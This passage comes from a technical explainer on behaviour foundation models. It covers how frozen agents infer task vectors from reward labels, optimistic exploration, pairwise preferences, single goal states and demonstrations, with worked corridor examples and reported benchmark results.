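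ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

where ψ(s, z) stands for the successor features of that policy from the current state. The first term is the estimated value. The second is a bonus for behaviours that lead to poorly explored features. A behaviour can therefore win because it looks good or because the agent knows little about it. If it turns out badly, the new labels shrink the ellipsoid and the agent tries something else.

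An exact search over all candidates is impractical, so Rupf and colleagues sample 128 vectors from around the ellipsoid and take the best. A step then takes about 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for running the policy alone. They also tested a variant based on Thompson sampling, which needs no search. It treats ẑ and V⁻¹ as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, draws one vector and acts on it. The draws vary widely when the agent is uncertain and converge on one behaviour as labels accumulate.

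### One wrong step in the corridor

Suppose the corridor's reward is −x, so the left end is worth 2 and the right end −2. The agent has the features (1, x/√2), starts in the middle and has no information about the reward. With λ = β = 1, walking left and walking right both score 16.7, entirely from the bonus. Suppose the agent goes right, reaches cell 1 and receives a reward of −1.

One label can't determine two weights, but the ridge estimate is now (-0.4, -0.28), which gives the reward −0.4 − 0.2x. The scores from cell 1 are as follows:

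| Destination | Estimated value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | -8.0 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Left-hand end | -0.6 | 15.7 | 15.1 |

The agent turns round, walks to the left-hand end and stays there. Its total discounted reward from the start is 14.4, whereas an agent that already knew the task would have collected 19. The difference of 4.6 is its regret, the reward it lost by having to learn the task.

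### How much reward the agent can lose

Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected regret over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the length of the task vector. So quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode.

The proof assumes that the agent predicts its successor features perfectly and always follows the best policy for its vector. It also assumes that the reward is a linear combination of the features plus random noise, that the search finds the exact best candidate, and that the features and the true task vector are bounded. It applies only to a version of OpTI-BFM that changes z only at the start of each episode. In experiments, this version improved more slowly than the one that changes z at every step, but it eventually reached the same performance.

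Real agents violate the first two assumptions. When Rupf and colleagues allow for forecasting errors and rewards outside the span, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n. The bound then no longer rules out a fixed loss in every episode, the size of which depends on the size of the errors.

### Tests on simulated bodies

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on an FB agent with 50-number vectors, using four tasks for each of three simulated bodies, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM performed as well on all 12 tasks as a vector fitted to 50,000 labelled states from the training data. Thompson sampling did clearly worse on Cheetah but otherwise came close. LoLA, a search method that does not use the linear link between features and rewards, improved more slowly. Rupf and colleagues chose the best of three values of β for each body,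 but they report that the choice mattered little.

Vectors fitted to the first few thousand labels that OpTI-BFM collected generally performed better than vectors fitted to the same number of labels from random behaviours. They also tended to perform better than vectors fitted to data from an exploration method that ignored the task.

The estimate can start from existing labels and keep changing, and two further tests made use of this. In the first, Rupf and colleagues gave the agent some labelled training states before it began to act. Its first-episode performance rose quickly with the number of these states, so a small set of labels can replace much of the agent's early exploration.

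In the second, the target speed for Walker rose or fell during a single run of 30,000 steps. Plain OpTI-BFM adapted poorly because its 10,000 or more old labels outweighed the new ones. The researchers then multiplied the weight of every old label by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, at each step. With ρ = 0.999, all past labels together never weigh more than 1,000 new ones. This change helped the agent follow the changing speed more closely. When ρ was too small, the agent discounted old labels so fast that it stayed uncertain and sometimes settled on poor behaviour.

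OpTI-BFM uses the features both to decide where to go and to interpret what it finds there, so a reward outside their span impairs both steps. When Rupf and colleagues artificially enlarged the part of Cheetah's rewards that the features can't represent, OpTI-BFM generally lost somewhat more performance than the vector fitted to independently collected labels.

### What the labels and the wrong guesses cost

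Five thousand steps produce 5,000 labels, a tenth of the number used for the comparison vector but still half of the 10,000 that Touati and colleagues used. A sensor or a meter can supply them, but a person who takes five seconds per label would need almost seven hours. The basic form of OpTI-BFM therefore deals better with missing data than with labels that take a lot of human time.

A variant asks for a label only when labelling the current state would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount. On the easier tasks, it performed as well with about a tenth of the labels. This saves human effort, but the agent had to act in the environment for longer to collect the same number of labels.

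While the agent is identifying the task, it acts on guesses that are often wrong. In a maze where only the goal cell gave a reward, OpTI-BFM explored the whole maze before it settled at the goal. This was hard to avoid, because every unrewarded cell looked the same. An agent whose vector comes from labels collected in advance can still misbehave, but it doesn't have to try out unsuitable behaviours to identify the task.

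A robot that will do the same job for months can tolerate five poor episodes, but if it does the job only once, those episodes may be all it gets. Regret also measures only lost reward, so if the reward is forward speed, breaking a vase adds no regret. The proof also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover a fall that damages the robot for all later episodes. Starting from a few labelled states reduces the number of wrong guesses, but the method has no way to mark a behaviour as too dangerous to try.

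### Inferring the vector from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score either one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) infers task vectors from such comparisons. A person sees two recorded segments of behaviour of equal length and picks the better one or declares a tie. The agent doesn't have to act while the person chooses.

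They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the person usually, but not always, picks the segment with the higher total reward. If the reward is φ(s)·z, the model becomes

P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ̄₁ − φ̄₂)·z))

where φ̄₁ and φ̄₂ are the average features of the two segments. (The model has a setting for how noisy the choices are, and Yang and colleagues set it to the segment length, which turns totals into averages.) The best z is the one that makes the observed choices most probable. Finding it is an ordinary logistic regression with one weight per feature. The problem is convex, so a gradient search can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

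A more obvious approach is to train a separate network to predict rewards from the comparisons and use its predictions as labels. Yang and colleagues tried this on two Walker tasks. The predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and vectors fitted to them performed much worse than vectors fitted to the true rewards.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a person prefers a corridor segment that visits cells 0 and 1 to one that visits cells 0 and −1. The average features are (1, 0.35) and (1, −0.35), and their difference is (0, 0.71). The first feature cancels, so the choice gives no information about its weight. This happens whenever the two segments are equally long, because adding a constant to the reward changes both totals by the same amount.

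The scale of the reward is also uncertain. Second weights of 1 and 10 both favour the right-hand segment, but the model predicts that choice with a probability of 67% for a weight of 1 and 99.9% for a weight of 10. If the person always chooses the right-hand segment, the fit keeps improving however large the weight gets. If the person sometimes chooses the other, the fitted weight stays finite, but a small reward judged carefully can't be distinguished from a large reward judged carelessly. Yang and colleagues therefore rescale z to a fixed length and use only its direction.

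*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains when such gaps matter. Several rewards may fit even unlimited data, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. For a single task, the unknown scale is harmless, and so is the unknown constant as long as the agent can't end the task early. Scale matters when combining tasks. If one set of comparisons gives a vector for running and another gives one for raised arms, neither set shows how much speed to give up for a raised arm.

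Missing comparisons are a more serious problem. If a robot's arms hang down in every recorded segment, the choices can't determine the weight on arm height, even though this weight affects behaviour. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the lost value that depends on the number of comparisons, how well they cover the least-covered combination of features, and the agent's error.

### Results with comparisons

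Yang and colleagues tested their method on 16 tasks, four for each of four simulated bodies. For each task, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments by their total true reward. The table gives average scores out of 1,000. In the first two columns of results, the FB agent stays frozen and only the source of its vector differs. In the third, the researchers trained the agent further on the comparisons for around ten hours, so those results are not zero-shot. OPRL, which learns a reward from comparisons and then trains a policy for it, had the highest overall average of the five earlier preference-based methods in the study.

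| Body | FB, 2,000 comparisons | FB, 10,000 reward labels | FB trained further, 2,000 comparisons | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 386 | 622 | 276 |
| Walker | 533 | 720 | 763 | 254 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 562 | 847 | 631 |
| Point mass in a maze | 69 | 399 | 571 | 338 |

With a frozen agent, comparisons did slightly better than reward labels on two bodies and worse on the other two. The two don't cover equal amounts of data, since 2,000 pairs of segments contain up to 800,000 states. Comparisons almost failed in the maze because rewards there are so rare that most pairs would have counted as ties. The researchers therefore had the program pick a winner however small the difference.

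The version with further training also worked with fewer comparisons. On Quadruped, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered its score by only about 10%. Yang and colleagues don't report this test for the frozen agent, so it is unclear how few comparisons are enough for zero-shot use.

The tests with real human choices all involved further training and used sets of 100 to 200 comparisons. In two of these sets, which concern a robot hand turning a pen, 60% and 55% of the choices contradicted the true reward. The people may have chosen carelessly, or may have cared about something the reward leaves out. The trained agent still scored 70 and 89 on these tasks, against 76 and 75 for the best earlier method. But choices that agree with the reward less often than coin flips would can't have given the agent much information about it, so these scores are weak evidence that human comparisons conveyed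 the task.

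## A single goal state

Often a person cares only about a result, such as a robot standing at a door or a cube lying on a shelf. The shortest way to state such a task is to give the agent one state to reach. An FB agent needs no reward labels for this, because it can use the goal's encoding, B(g), as the task vector.

### From a goal to a vector

A goal g amounts to a reward of 1 in state g and 0 everywhere else. The usual average of r(s) B(s) then has only one nonzero term:

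z = ρ(g) B(g)

where ρ(g) is the share of the training data that g makes up. This share only scales the reward, so Touati and Ollivier drop it and set z = B(g). In a continuous environment, a single state has no share of its own. The reward can instead go to a small region around g, at a height of one divided by the region's share. The average is then the mean of B over the region, which approaches B(g) as the region shrinks. For an agent built on successor features, the regression formula gives z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ φ(g).

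Naming the goal also avoids a sampling problem. If one in 10,000 recorded states counts as reaching the goal, a random sample of 10,000 states contains no goal state about 37% of the time. All the labels are then 0, so the fitted vector is 0 too.

Touati and colleagues rescale every task vector to length √d, where d is the number of entries, so that a typical entry is about 1 in size. The policy network is trained only on vectors of this length. Half are goal vectors for random recorded states and half point in random directions, so goal vectors are a kind of input the network has been trained on. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with BFM-Zero's backward map, whose vectors have 256 entries and therefore a length of 16.

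Touati and Ollivier introduced the rule in 2021 and tested it in mazes, a Pac-Man game and a simulated robot arm. It compared well with agents trained specifically on goals, but the environments were small by today's standards, so later tests are a better guide to how well it works.

### Why the corridor agent still overshoots

In the corridor with two features, the goal x = 1 gives z = (1, 0.71), or (1.15, 0.82) after rescaling to length √2. This vector points in the same direction as the one fitted to reward labels for cell 1, so the agent again walks through the goal and stays at the right-hand end. Before rescaling, the represented reward is 1.5 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2.

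Cell 2 has the higher represented reward because its feature vector is longer. Touati and colleagues avoid this by giving every B(s) the same length. If B's second-moment matrix is also the identity, the represented reward in state s is B(s)·B(g). With equal lengths, this product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the represented reward peaks at the goal, though other states with similar encodings may have rewards nearly as high.

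The choice of features matters more than their number. In Touati and colleagues' example of n cells arranged in a ring, the two features cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) are enough for an exactly optimal policy to reach any cell, because the represented reward falls off smoothly on both sides of the goal. In a maze, the coordinates x and y describe the position completely but can only represent rewards of the form ax + by, which have no peak inside a room. Touati and colleagues attribute the failure of autoencoder features in the maze to this limitation (an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input). On one of their datasets, the average return over 20 goals was 4 with these features and 710 with FB.

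### Agents that take the goal as input

A goal-conditioned agent isn't limited by the span of a fixed set of features, because it never has to rebuild a reward from them. Di Ventura and colleagues describe its task space as the set of states. In a typical version, the agent trains on many goals and loses one point per step until it reaches the given goal.

The drawback is that a goal-conditioned agent can only be given goals. In *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) tested one on 16 reward-based tasks, such as walking and flipping, by giving it the recorded state with the highest reward as its goal. It did much worse than their own agent, which could use the whole reward. Touati and colleagues tried to extend a goal-based method to general rewards by adding up its values for single goals, and got very poor results everywhere except in a maze.

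### A goal as a direction

The agent that Park and colleagues developed, called HILP, accepts both kinds of instruction. Its features place states so that the distance between two of them matches the travel time:

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ≈ smallest number of steps from s to g

The policy then learns to move through this feature space in any direction. For each random unit vector z, it earns (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z for a step from s to s′, which is the distance covered in direction z. To reach a goal, the agent heads straight for it:

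z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

The vector now depends on the current state s, so the agent recalculates it at every step. In the corridor, the single feature φ(x) = x gives exact travel times. With cell 1 as the goal, z is +1 in every cell to its left and −1 in cell 2, so an agent that overshoots turns back. No fixed vector could do this with the same feature, because it would always send the agent in one direction. In cell 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the designer has to add a rule for stopping.

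Park and colleagues prove that this method reaches goals in the fewest possible steps, if the environment is deterministic and

4ε₁ + ε₂ < 1

Here ε₁ is the largest error in any distance, measured in steps, and ε₂ is the largest error in the direction of movement. Even with no error in direction, every distance must therefore be right to within a quarter of a step, which is demanding in a maze that takes hundreds of steps to cross.

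In some environments, distances between points cannot exactly match the number of steps between states. Suppose four cells A, B, C and D form a ring. A and C are two steps apart and B is one step from each, so B must lie halfway between them. The same is true of D, which puts B and D in the same place, although they are two steps apart. One-way moves also prevent an exact match, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions, while a robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need twenty to climb back.

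To reduce the effect of such errors, Park and colleagues give the agent a closer target. They choose a recorded state about halfway to the goal, then one halfway to that state, then one halfway to that, and the agent aims for the last one. The table gives average scores out of 100 for pairs of datasets. The goal-conditioned agent is the stronger of two trained by reinforcement learning.

| Task | FB with B(g) | HILP | HILP with midpoints | Goal-conditioned agent |
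|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0.0 | 47.5 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.0 | 21.7 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.5 | 59.7 | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Midpoints help most where the goal is furthest away, and slightly reduce performance in the kitchen. The search takes little compute, but it is a form of planning, so the plain HILP column is the fairer measure of a zero-shot agent. The zeros for FB are probably due more to how these particular agents were trained than to the rule z = B(g), since other FB agents reach goals in such mazes.

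*Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (Boock, Akgül and colleagues, 2026) addresses the one-way problem by making the distance depend on direction. It multiplies the HILP distance by a penalty that grows as the path between two states turns away from a learned direction for the goal. The agent then searches a graph of recorded states for the shortest route. It scored 79.0 and 73.8 on the two datasets for the very large maze, against 62.5 and 65.2 with undirected distances. HILP with midpoints scored 39.8 and 56.0 in the same study. But the robot can walk through these mazes in either direction, so the results provide little evidence about irreversible moves.

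### Inferred vectors against goal-conditioned control

Tu and colleagues compared a goal-conditioned agent with a zero-shot agent on the nine OGBench task families, using the HILP representation throughout. The goal-conditioned agent received the goal, while the zero-shot agent received a vector inferred from labelled states, either by least squares or by BLS, the ranking-based refinement.

| Method | Average success (%) |
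|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned control | 37.7 |
| Least-squares inference | 31.1 |
| BLS | 39.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the choice of vector. The comparison with goal-conditioned control is less direct, because the researchers trained that agent separately for its own objective. That agent also scored only 1.4 points below BLS, a gap too small to mean much with three training runs per method.

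Results varied by task. BLS did particularly well in several mazes, while goal-conditioned control still outperformed it on some manipulation tasks, including moving two cubes and arranging a scene with several objects. On the two-cube task, BLS had raised success from 2.8% to 25.6%, so a better vector closed part of the gap. Neither inference method used HILP's option of recalculating the direction at every step.

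### What one state leaves unsaid

A state contains every detail of a situation, including many the person doesn't care about. Someone who wants a robot at the door may pick a recorded state in which its left arm happens to be raised. The state doesn't show whether the raised arm is part of the task. Touati and Ollivier partly fix this by training B on only the relevant part of the state. In their Pac-Man experiment, B received just the character's position, while F still received the full state. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended only on position, but someone had to decide before training that nothing else would matter.

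A goal state also doesn't specify how quickly the agent should reach it. For an FB agent, the discount factor determines how much it gains by arriving early. With γ = 0.98, arriving ten steps later reduces the value by 18%. The discount factor is fixed during training, so B(g) can't be used to request a slower approach. A HILP agent likewise always tries to arrive in as few steps as possible.

Nor does a goal rule out any route. To keep the agent away from certain states, Touati and Ollivier subtract their encodings:

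z = B(g) − λ × (sum of B(s) over the forbidden states s)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty and also has to make up for the unknown shares of these states in the data, so choosing it takes some trial and error. The formula can fail when feature vectors are short. Suppose the person tries to stop the corridor agent from overshooting cell 1 by forbidding cell 2. With two features, no value of λ makes the agent stop in cell 1. The represented reward becomes (1 − λ) + (0.5 − λ)x, so the agent still walks to the right-hand end if λ is below 0.5, walks to the left-hand end if λ is above 0.5, and has no preference if λ is exactly 0.5.

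A goal state doesn't specify whether the agent should stay there after reaching it. An FB agent treats the goal as a reward it can collect at every step, so it tries to stay. A goal-conditioned agent whose training episodes end on arrival isn't trained on what to do next. If someone wants a robot to press a button and move on, an FB agent may keep holding it down.

### Several acceptable goals

When more than one state is acceptable, the person can give a set of them. A reward of 1 for every state in the set makes z proportional to the average of B over the recorded states in that set. Averaging can also remove irrelevant details. If the set contains many states with the robot at the door and its arms in different positions, the parts of B that depend on the arms tend to cancel, while the parts that depend on location remain.

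Averaging encodings can also cancel out the instruction. If either end of the corridor is acceptable, the encodings (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41) average to (1, 0). This represents the same reward in every cell, so the agent has no reason to move. With x² − 2 as a third feature, the regression formula gives a represented reward of 2.43 at both ends and −0.43 in the middle, so the agent walks to one of the ends.

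The set has to contain only acceptable states. When Tu and colleagues averaged B over the 100 recorded states closest to each target pose of a simulated humanoid, the agent succeeded only about a third as often as with B(g) alone. These states may not have been close enough to the targets.

### Goals that cannot be held

A person might choose a pose at the top of a jump as the goal. No policy can stay there, so an FB agent can at best return to it repeatedly. If the vector represented the reward exactly, the agent would keep jumping, because no other behaviour would earn any reward.

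With an inexact vector, the agent may never jump. Suppose the reward the vector represents is 1 at the top of the jump and 0.4 when the robot stands on tiptoe with its arms raised. Each jump takes 20 steps, and the reward averages 0.3 over the 19 steps away from the top. Jumping then averages 0.335 per step, less than the 0.4 for standing on tiptoe. Over a long enough period, the agent collects more reward by holding a pose that resembles the goal than by repeatedly jumping to reach it.

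Boock and colleagues build their method on a different quantity, the expected number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. By this measure, staying near the goal earns no credit, and a single jump that reaches it is enough. HILP's distances also measure the time to arrival, so both methods suit a goal that the agent only needs to pass through, but neither specifies how the agent should land.

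## Demonstrations

A demonstration records the states that someone passed through, sometimes together with the actions they took, so it includes a route and a pace, which a goal state doesn't specify. But the recording doesn't show which details matter. Someone who shows a robot how to cross a room may want it to copy the motion moment by moment, including a pause halfway, or may only want it to achieve the demonstrator's goal of reaching the other side.

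These two aims need different measures of success. Tirinzoni and colleagues count a recorded human motion as tracked only if the simulated body stays within a set distance of it from start to finish. They also use a looser measure, which compares the two sets of poses without requiring the same timing. An agent that makes the right movements slightly late can fail the first measure but do well on the second.

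*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni et al., 2024) presents several ways to turn a demonstration into a task vector z. All of them keep the FB agent frozen and change only z.

### Averaging the demonstrated states

The quickest method treats the demonstration as evidence of a reward. Let ρₑ(s) be the share of the demonstration spent in state s, and ρ(s) the share of the training data that s makes up. The assumed reward is

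r(s) = ρₑ(s) / ρ(s)

so a state is worth more if it is more common in the demonstration than in the training data. The FB formula for z is the sum of ρ(s) r(s) B(s) over all states. The shares ρ(s) cancel, which leaves

z = sum over states of ρₑ(s) B(s) = the average of B over the demonstrated states

This requires neither the demonstrator's actions nor the training data. For an agent built on successor features, the same reward gives z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ times the average of φ over the demonstrated states.

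The assumed reward can be enormous for a state that is rare in the training data. Pirotta and colleagues therefore also tried r = ρₑ / (ρ + ρₑ), which never exceeds 1. It gives

z = C (C + Cₑ)⁻¹ × (average of B over the demonstrated states)

where C is the second-moment matrix of B over the training data and Cₑ is the same matrix over the demonstration.

Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor starts in the middle, walks to the right end and stays there for three more steps. The cells visited after the start are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so the average position is 1.8. With two features, z is (1, 1.27), and the agent also walks to the right end and stays there.

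### Matching actions or future states

If the recording includes actions, z can be chosen to make those actions as probable as possible. Gradient descent adjusts z to minimise

−(sum over steps t of ln π_z(aₜ | sₜ))

where π_z(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy for z takes the demonstrated action aₜ in state sₜ. Ordinary behavioural cloning uses the same loss to train a whole network, which usually takes many demonstrations. Here only the entries of z can change, and each policy on offer is roughly optimal for some reward, so one demonstration can be enough. The search still needs a good starting point. Starting from the averaged vector, it reached 68.2% of the demonstrator's reward in Pirotta and colleagues' tests, compared with 19.1% from a random vector.

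Other methods compare where the demonstrator went with where each policy would go. The FB agent's forecast of the discounted total of B, starting from sₜ and following the policy for z, is C F(sₜ, z). Feature matching compares this with the total along the rest of the recording, and minimises the average over t of

‖C F(sₜ, z) − (B(sₜ₊₁) + γ B(sₜ₊₂) + γ² B(sₜ₊₃) + ...)‖²

This needs gradient steps but no actions. To match the distribution of visited states instead of their features, the loss becomes the average over t of

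F(sₜ, z)ᵀ C F(sₜ, z) − 2 F(sₜ, z)·(B(sₜ₊₁) + γ B(sₜ₊₂) + ...)

The two losses differ only by a constant when C is the identity matrix. FB training pushes C towards the identity, so the two losses should give similar results.

Both losses make a separate comparison starting from each demonstrated state, because averaging over starting states can hide differences between policies. Suppose one policy switches between two rooms at every step and another never leaves the room where it starts. If each room is equally likely to be the starting point, both policies spend half their time in each room on average.

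A recording shows only one possible future, and it eventually stops. A further variant therefore looks at one step at a time. The forecast from sₜ should equal B of the next state plus γ times the forecast from there, so the loss is

‖C F(sₜ, z) − B(sₜ₊₁) − γ C F(sₜ₊₁, z)‖²

with the last term held fixed during each gradient step.

### When the order of events matters

The methods so far choose one vector for the whole behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator paces the corridor from end to end, repeatedly visiting cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, -1, -2 and -1. The average position is 0, so z = (1, 0) with two features. This gives the agent no reason to move, as in the earlier example where either end was an acceptable goal. With x² − 2 as a third feature, the represented reward peaks in the middle, so the agent stands still there.

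Adding more features of the position can't solve this problem. In the middle cell, the demonstrator sometimes goes right and sometimes left, and a fixed policy based only on the current cell can't determine which move comes next. If the state also included the direction of travel, a single policy could pace back and forth. Pirotta and colleagues note that the states of their simulated bodies include speeds. Where speeds aren't enough, they suggest training B on pairs of successive states.

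The other solution is to change z over time. Pirotta and colleagues use a moving goal,

zₜ = B(sₜ₊ₖ)

which directs the agent to the demonstrated state k steps ahead. They set k to 10. For motion tracking, Do and colleagues use a sliding window instead:

zₜ = B(sₜ) + B(sₜ₊₁) + ... + B(sₜ₊H), rescaled to the standard length

Neither rule needs actions or gradient steps. In the corridor, a window over the next two demonstrated cells restores the pacing. The agent moves right when their average position is positive and left when it is negative.

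| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -1 | 0 |
| Average of the next two cells | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -1 |

From step 3 onwards, the agent paces from end to end, one step behind the demonstrator. The window has to be short compared with the events whose order it should preserve. If it covered a full lap of eight cells, z would be (1, 0) again.

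Pirotta and colleagues tested the moving goal on sequences of yoga poses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each pose lasted 100 steps, and the recording then switched instantly to the next, which is physically impossible. The moving goal scored 49.5, an agent trained specifically to reach goals scored 50.8, and a transformer trained to predict actions from recordings scored 17.6.

When z changes over time, the agent needs a stream of vectors from one recording and has no further instruction when the recording ends. An averaged vector selects a policy that can start anywhere and run for as long as needed.

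### How well the methods worked

Pirotta and colleagues ran their main tests on 21 tasks in four simulated environments. For each task, a separate agent trained on the true reward served as the demonstrator. The FB agent, trained on undirected exploration, received a single demonstration. The table gives the FB agent's reward as a percentage of the demonstrator's, averaged over all tasks.

| How z is chosen | Needs actions | Needs gradient steps | Time to find z | Score (%) |
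|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the actions | Yes | Yes | 1 minute | 68.2 |
| Average of B | No | No | Under 5 seconds | 68.8 |
| Average of B, capped reward | No | No | Under 5 seconds | 68.5 |
| Feature matching | No | Yes | 3 minutes | 50.9 |
| State-distribution matching | No | Yes | 3 minutes | 50.0 |
| One-step feature matching | No | Yes | 4 minutes | 59.1 |
| Moving goal | No | No | Under 5 seconds | 76.6 |

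Ordinary behavioural cloning scored 30.9% and took over three hours per task. The best conventional method scored 70.0% and took seven hours. The averaged vector came close to that score in a few seconds. The matching methods may have done worse because they rely on F's forecasts, while the averaged vector depends only on B.

Two of the maze tasks show the difference between copying a motion and reaching the same result. Both require the agent to reach the bottom-left room, but one penalises the short route, so its demonstrator goes the long way round.

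| Task | Demonstrator's reward | Average of B | Moving goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the room | 813 | 817 | 800 |
| Reach the room the long way round | 666 | -77 | 544 |

The averaged vector does as well as the demonstrator on the first task but scores below zero on the second, presumably because the agent takes the penalised route. The moving goal keeps most of the reward because it directs the agent along the demonstrated path.

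Copying works less well when the agent starts from a different position than the demonstration. In another test, the walking demonstrations began in mid-stride, while the agent started in a random position and had to get into its stride first. The starting points also differed in the other environments. The averaged vector kept 96% of its original score, the moving goal 87% and feature matching 78%. This reduced the moving goal's lead over the averaged vector to less than one percentage point, at 66.9% against 66.1%.

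Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to 100 barely changed the averaged vector's score, which went from 68.8% to 68.6%, while ordinary behavioural cloning improved from 30.9% to 76.0%. Pirotta and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in the FB agent. Results on individual tasks support this explanation. When the walker had to run, its demonstrator collected a reward of 846, but all seven methods in the table collected between 228 and 344. These methods choose z in very different ways, so the shortfall is more likely to come from errors in the agent than from errors in encoding the demonstrations.

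These results come from favourable conditions, since each demonstrator was maximising a reward and the researchers chose the FB agents' training settings by their scores on reward tasks in the same environments. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that FB agents had so far worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. It changes how the policy learns from recordings so that FB agents can also learn from data showing complex behaviour.

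Tirinzoni and colleagues also used demonstrations during training. Some of the vectors their humanoid trains on are each computed by averaging B over a motion-capture clip, and an added reward encourages the policy for each of these vectors to visit states like those in its clip. So when a person later supplies a demonstration, its averaged vector is a kind of input the humanoid has already trained on.

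### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

An averaged vector rewards the states where the demonstrator spent time, which may not be where the demonstrator wanted to be. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that such a vector can select the wrong policy even if the FB agent is perfect. In an example equivalent to theirs, a person in one room pushes a stiff door to a second room. Each push gets the person through half the time, and there is no way back. With a discount factor of 0.5, the person spends two thirds of the discounted time in the first room. If B gives each room its own entry and both rooms are equally common in the training data, the assumed reward is higher in the first room, so the agent never pushes the door.

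The proof depends on giving early steps more weight. Pirotta and colleagues count every step equally, so if the recording continues long after the door opens, the second room dominates the average. The danger is greatest when the recording ends as soon as the demonstrator arrives. If a corridor demonstrator walks from the left-hand end to cell 1 and the recording stops there, the cells visited after the start are -1, 0 and 1. With three features, the represented reward is highest in cell 0, so the agent stops one cell short.

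The example also counts less against FB imitation as a whole than against the averaged vector. Feature matching would choose correctly between the two policies, because only pushing the door leads to the same future as the demonstration. But feature matching scored worse than averaging in Pirotta and colleagues' experiments, so this advantage may be hard to get with an imperfect agent.

Wantlin and colleagues replace the averaged vector with an inferred goal. They assume that the demonstrator wants to reach some goal g and usually, but not always, acts well. The probability of a path τ is then

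P(τ | g) = P(environment) × exp(total reward of τ for goal g) / Z_g

where P(environment) is the probability of the environment's responses to the actions in τ. The constant Z_g makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(total reward of τ for goal g) / Z_g

Z_g is large for goals that are easy to reach. Suppose a building has ten equally available paths. All ten go through the hallway, and one also goes into the storeroom. A path earns a reward of 3 if it visits the goal, and e³ is about 20. For the hallway, Z_g is 10 × 20 = 200. For the storeroom, it is 20 + 9 = 29, because the nine other paths earn a reward of 0 and each add e⁰ = 1. If the demonstrator takes the path into the storeroom, the probability of that path is 20/200 = 0.10 if the goal is the hallway and 20/29 = 0.69 if it is the storeroom. The storeroom is about seven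 times as likely to be the goal, although the path visits both places. Without dividing by Z_g, both goals would get the same score.

Calculating Z_g directly is impractical in a large environment, so the agent learns to infer goals from practice instead. During training, it draws a goal, pursues it with its goal-conditioned policy, and records the path. A second network learns to predict the goal from the path. Many of these paths pass through the hallway on the way to other goals, so the network learns that passing through the hallway is weak evidence about the goal.

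The consistency result is that this procedure recovers the correct probabilities for the demonstrator's goal under certain assumptions. The practice policy must be optimal, with the same kind of randomness as the demonstrator, and each goal must be as common during practice as it is among demonstrators. The demonstrator must also be pursuing a single goal. Someone pacing a corridor or avoiding a room violates this last assumption.

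The second network estimates the goal separately from each state and action, as a bell curve over goals, and multiplies the curves together. This amounts to averaging the estimates with more weight on the more certain ones. One revealing action can then outweigh many uninformative steps, whereas an averaged vector counts all steps equally. But the second network needs the demonstrator's actions, which motion capture doesn't record. A product of bell curves also has only one peak, so it can't represent a demonstrator who would accept either end of the corridor.

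Wantlin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that reaches for a point, an arm that pushes an object and a four-legged robot that walks to a position. It imitated better than FB and HILP agents on all three, even when the FB agent had trained on data from the demonstrator's own policy. The researchers then widened the meaning of "goal" to include height and velocity, so that the four-legged robot could imitate running forward, jumping and flipping. The method lost less reward than the FB and HILP agents on these tasks too.

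One comparison separates encoding error from agent error. The FB agent did better with B(g), where g was the goal inferred by the researchers' method, than with the average of B or with B of the last demonstrated state, so the averaged vector was part of the problem. But the FB agent still did worse than the researchers' agent when both had the same goal, so its policies were also weaker.

The last demonstrated state was a good guess at the goal in the three goal-reaching tasks, where the robot can stay at its goal. This guess fails for a jump, because the recording may end after the landing. The tests also favour the new method in some ways. The goal-reaching demonstrators came from the same type of algorithm as the imitator, and the FB agents learned mostly from their own online experience instead of a large, varied dataset. The researchers trained each type of policy with only one random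 seed.

### One demonstration, many rewards

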